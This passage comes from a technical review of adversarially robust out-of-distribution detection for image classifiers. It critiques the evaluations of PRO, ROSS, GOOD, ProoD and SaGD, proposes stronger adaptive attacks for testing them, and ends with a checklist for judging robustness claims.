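It records s at every step and keeps the highest value, as a careful ID→OOD attack would. The detector has no labels showing which images are ID, so both methods treat all images alike. They help only if the step changes OOD and ID scores by different amounts.

For one small step, the earlier first-order formula gives s(x) − η‖g‖₁ for ODIN and s(x) + η‖g‖₁ for PRO, where g is the gradient of the score. ODIN therefore widens the gap between ID and OOD scores if the score is steeper around ID images, and PRO widens it if the score is steeper around OOD images. Suppose one step can change an ID image's confidence of 0.90 by 0.02 and an OOD image's confidence of 0.80 by 0.10. PRO lowers them to 0.88 and 0.70, so the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.18. ODIN raises them to 0.92 and 0.90, so the gap shrinks to 0.02.

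The two assumptions can't both hold for the same score, but ODIN also divides the logits by a temperature, which changes the score's steepness around each image. Chen and colleagues argue that ODIN mostly creates false confidence on near-OOD images. In their CIFAR-10 tests without attacks, the average AUROC was 89.83% for MSP, 86.26% for ODIN and 90.06% for PRO with MSP. PRO improved GEN, the entropy-like score in HALO's tests, slightly more, from 90.30% to 91.79%. The benefit was smaller on ImageNet.

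None of this makes PRO a defence. Chen and colleagues use only clean images in their main tests. They also report larger gains on a network they describe as adversarially trained, but they chose it from a list of models that resist common corruptions such as noise. Resistance to corruption is little evidence of resistance to an attacker who follows gradients.

Stoica and colleagues attacked both PRO and ODIN, and found that PRO protects better against ID→OOD attacks than against OOD→ID attacks. A plausible reason is that an attacked ID image is already near a local peak of the score, so PRO's extra uphill steps add little, while they still raise the scores of the clean OOD images. ODIN hardly changes the results for either attack.

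Their attack, however, followed the gradient of the underlying score and ignored PRO's own steps. PRO's score is approximately the maximum of s near the image, so its gradient is approximately the gradient of s at the point where that maximum occurs. It isn't difficult to attack PRO directly by running its steps, taking the gradient of s at the highest point found, and using that gradient to update the original image. This takes a few extra passes through the network for each attack step.

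### ROSS: the median of 25 noisy copies

ROSS, the detector that Stoica and colleagues introduced in 2026, replaces the gradient step with random noise. It works on top of an existing score such as MSP:

1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to make 25 noisy copies of the image.
2. Compute the ordinary OOD score of every copy.
3. Take the median m of the 25 scores, and their spread v, the median distance of the scores from m.
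4. Compare m with τ, the value that 95% of held-out ID images fall below.
5. If m is at least τ, the final score is m. If m is below τ, lower the score further by (λ/v)(τ − m), where λ is 0.05.

The idea is that scores around ID images are more stable, so a small spread is evidence that an image is ID. If τ is 10 and the median is 8, a spread of 0.1 gives a final score of 7 and a spread of 0.02 gives 3. Stoica and colleagues apply this reduction only to images with a low median because some far-OOD images have stable but clearly abnormal scores.

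The bonus in ROSS only lowers scores that are already below τ, so it never moves an image from rejected to accepted. When τ is the decision threshold, ROSS makes the same decisions as the median alone, and any protection comes from the smoothing. The bonus can still change the AUROC, which depends on the order of all the scores. It also improves the paper's average FPR95 for GEN from 53.79% to 45.77%, which is possible only because the paper, like OpenOOD, seems to set the FPR95 threshold to catch 95% of OOD images.

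The table gives average AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset. The clean results in the first four rows come from Chen and colleagues, and all other results come from Stoica and colleagues. Both groups used the six OpenOOD sets and averaged over three trained networks.

| Detector | Clean | OOD→ID, 4/255 | OOD→ID, 8/255 | ID→OOD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.83% | 25.06% | 3.76% | 27.89% |
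| ODIN | 86.26% | 25.85% | 5.62% | 24.81% |
| GEN | 90.30% | 24.07% | 3.51% | 26.04% |
| PRO with GEN | 91.79% | 41.28% | 10.54% | 55.99% |
| ROSS with MSP | 84.19% | 69.98% | 52.65% | 52.29% |
| ROSS with GEN | 84.72% | 71.62% | 54.32% | 56.85% |

Unlike PRO, ROSS performs about equally well against both attacks. At 4/255 it still separates many of the images. At 8/255, ROSS with MSP reaches 52.65%, which is nearly 49 points above plain MSP but barely better than random scores would achieve. With CIFAR-100 as ID, ROSS with GEN falls to 43.94%, so it no longer helps.

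The protection lowers clean AUROC on CIFAR-10 by about six points, more than the "minimal" sacrifice the paper describes. The noise level controls the trade-off between protection and clean AUROC, as the results for ROSS with GEN show.

| Noise | Clean | OOD→ID, 2/255 | OOD→ID, 4/255 | OOD→ID, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15% | 77.65% | 55.65% | 18.94% |
| 0.05 | 89.55% | 79.34% | 66.65% | 43.85% |
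| 0.1 | 84.72% | 78.78% | 71.62% | 54.32% |
| 0.25 | 58.84% | 57.71% | 57.21% | 50.46% |

At the highest noise level, the strongest attack lowers the AUROC by only eight points, the smallest fall in the table. The fall is small because the detector could hardly recognise OOD images even without the attack.

### Did anyone attack ROSS itself?

The attacked results for ROSS come from 40 steps of PGD on the underlying score, and the noise may remove some of the perturbation's effect. An attacker who knew about the noise would account for it when computing the perturbation.

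An attacker can compute gradients through ROSS, because adding noise, running the network and taking a median can all be differentiated. This weakens Stoica and colleagues' argument that ROSS resists gradient attacks because it doesn't use gradients itself.

The ROSS paper's appendix covers an attack on the full method using expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many draws of the defence's randomness. The only setting tested used CIFAR-10 as ID, five noisy copies instead of 25, and a budget of 4/255. ROSS's AUROC was about three points higher than under the simpler attack. The appendix gives no table and doesn't list the number of steps or noise draws. It also mentions black-box attacks, which couldn't reliably fool ROSS at budgets up to 8/255.

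Stoica and colleagues take the adaptive attack's weaker result as support for their main test, and attribute it to the high variance of the averaged gradients. They cite earlier work that found no advantage for such attacks at low noise levels. But their adaptive attack may have been poorly tuned. An attacker who knows the whole system can always use the simpler attack, so the best adaptive attack is at least as strong as the simpler one.

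The median may be part of the problem, because with an odd number of copies its gradient comes entirely from the middle copy, which changes with every draw of noise. A better objective would be the average score over many noisy copies, with fresh noise at each step. The tester could start from the images that the simpler attack found and keep whichever version of each image the full detector rates as more normal, averaged over new noise. Until someone runs such an attack, the figures for ROSS are best read as upper limits on its robustness.

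ROSS does have a practical advantage over HALO because it needs no retraining. The 25 copies can go through the network in one batch, and Stoica and colleagues measured 11.43 milliseconds per image, compared with 9.6 for plain MSP.

### Proving a limit on the attack

A certificate does not depend on whether the attack was strong enough. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* computes one with interval bound propagation, which tracks a range of possible values through the network.

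The method first gives each pixel a range of ±ε around its value. If one unit computes 2a − 3b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1 and 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for the difference between every pair of logits. With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, the top probability can't be above 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹), or 23%, so no perturbation within the budget can make the classifier confident, whatever algorithm the attacker uses.

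The ranges are often too wide, because the method treats every input to a unit as independent. If a and b in the example always rise together, from (0.4, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.3), the output stays between 0.3 and 0.5. These errors build up over many layers, so for an ordinary network the final bound guarantees only that the confidence is below 100%.

The paper therefore trains its GOOD models to keep the bound low around outliers. GOOD₁₀₀ applies this to every training outlier. GOOD₈₀ applies it only to the 80% with the lowest bounds, because the outlier collection contains some images of the ID classes, and forcing low confidence on those also harms performance on ID images. The table shows results with CIFAR-10 as ID, CIFAR-100 as OOD and ε = 0.01. ACET trains on attacked outliers but computes no bounds.

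| Model | Classification accuracy | Clean AUROC | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| GOOD₈₀ | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD₁₀₀ | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

GOOD₁₀₀ keeps its classification accuracy but loses clean detection performance in exchange for its guarantee, which is still only slightly better than guessing. ACET has a much higher AUROC, both on clean images and under attack, but no guarantee. Its 0.0% means only that the bounds can't rule out an attack that reduces its AUROC to zero. The choice between ACET and GOOD₁₀₀ depends on how much one trusts the attack used to measure the 74.5%.

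Certified guarantees are stronger when the ID images look very different from the OOD images. For a classifier of house numbers at ε = 0.03, GOOD₁₀₀ has a guaranteed AUROC of 97.3% against CIFAR-100. Its classification accuracy is 96.3%, slightly higher than with ordinary training.

The guarantee holds only for the perturbation size and type of attack that the paper certified. On CIFAR-10, the certified budget of 0.01 is about 2.6/255, less than a third of the 8/255 used in most empirical tests. The bounds limit the confidence on attacked OOD images, so they don't prevent an attacker from getting an ID image rejected.

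ProoD, a 2022 method from the same research group, tries to reduce the drawbacks of certification by leaving the main classifier uncertified. A separate small network estimates the probability q that an image is ID, and only this network needs interval bounds. Each class's final probability is q times the classifier's probability plus (1 − q)/K, where K is the number of classes. If the bounds keep q below 0.2 and there are ten classes, the final confidence can't exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28, even if an attacker makes the main classifier assign one class a probability of 1.

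### When an attack makes the detector better

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) reports much higher robustness than HALO's. Its defence, SaGD, trains on attacked ID images without outliers and uses an optimiser that favours weights where small changes don't raise the loss much. The OOD score is the distance from an image's embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training embeddings. With CIFAR-10 as ID, SaGD's AUROC is 95.77% on clean images and averages 94.83% over clean images and five attacks at 8/255.

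All five attacks come from a standard toolbox and aim to change a classifier's prediction. Li and colleagues say they attack both ID and OOD images, but they don't describe any attack on the neighbour distance or any choice of label for the OOD images. The results therefore appear to measure resistance to loss attacks, and the AUROCs support this reading. The last column below shows results for a variant trained on PGD images instead of images from Jitter, the loss attack that SaGD normally uses.

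| Attack | SaGD, CIFAR-10 as ID | SaGD, CIFAR-100 as ID | PGD-trained variant, CIFAR-10 as ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.77% | 87.26% | 60.31% |
| FGSM, one step | 92.99% | 86.78% | 95.19% |
| PGD, ten steps | 94.70% | 88.13% | 75.42% |

Ten steps of PGD do less damage than one step of FGSM, and with CIFAR-100 as ID, detection is slightly better under PGD than on clean images. In the last column, FGSM raises the AUROC by almost 35 points. Li and colleagues describe that variant as "notably robust" to such attacks. But an attacker trying to fool the detector would have done better to leave the images unchanged. The perturbations must be changing the distances as a side effect, in a way that happens to help the detector.

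Testing a defence against stronger versions of the same attacks isn't enough to show that it has worked. SaGD's AUROC was 94.18% after 100 steps of Auto-PGD and 94.50% after 1,000. AutoAttack lowered it to 93.01%, but AutoAttack, like Auto-PGD, targets the classifier rather than the detector's score.

The same paper reports that an undefended Mahalanobis detector kept an AUROC of 73.58% under PGD at 8/255. Fort's attack on the Mahalanobis score itself reduced the AUROC to 41.33% at 1/255, though with a different encoder and CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset. SaGD may still be more robust than other detectors, because its training could make the embedding harder to move. A direct test would perturb OOD images to lower their neighbour distance and ID images to raise it.

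### What a reader should demand

A paper that claims a robust detector should report enough for a reader to answer these questions:

1. **Did the attack follow the final score?** It should include every part of the detector that affects the decision, such as noise, smoothing and preprocessing. If the paper attacks a simpler score instead, it should also try the full one and keep the worse result for each image.
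2. **Are there separate results for OOD→ID and ID→OOD attacks?** A method can trade one for the other. In HALO, separate β weights for ID images and outliers shift its robustness towards either attack, though only by about half a point on average. A result for both attacks at once should come in addition to these, because it doesn't show which one the detector fails to resist.
3. **Are clean and attacked AUROC side by side, with classification accuracy?** A small fall means little if the detector was poor to begin with. An attacked AUROC near 50% means that the detector has stopped working, even if the undefended score did far worse. Someone who plans to use the detector also needs the share of attacked images that pass at a fixed threshold.
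4. **Does the test cover several budgets?** The order of the methods can change. HALO beats ATOM under OOD→ID attacks at most budgets with CIFAR-10 as ID, but ATOM is slightly better at 1/255. The range should extend past the budget used in training, since a defence may fail just beyond it.
5. **Do the OOD sets include near and far images, and images unlike the training outliers?** On German traffic signs, HALO kept an AUROC of 98.33% under OOD→ID attacks, but the only OOD images were textures. Outlier exposure scored 99.97% on clean TinyImageNet images after training on a closely related set of outliers, and 90.63% on CIFAR-100.
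6. **Does the defence work with more than one ID dataset?** ATOM averaged 64.6% under OOD→ID attacks with CIFAR-10 as ID. With CIFAR-100 as ID and the same budget, it scored below 0.1% on every OOD set.
7. **Is there evidence that the attack was working?** The earlier checks on steps, random starts and budgets apply here too, and the AUROC under attack should never be higher than on clean images.
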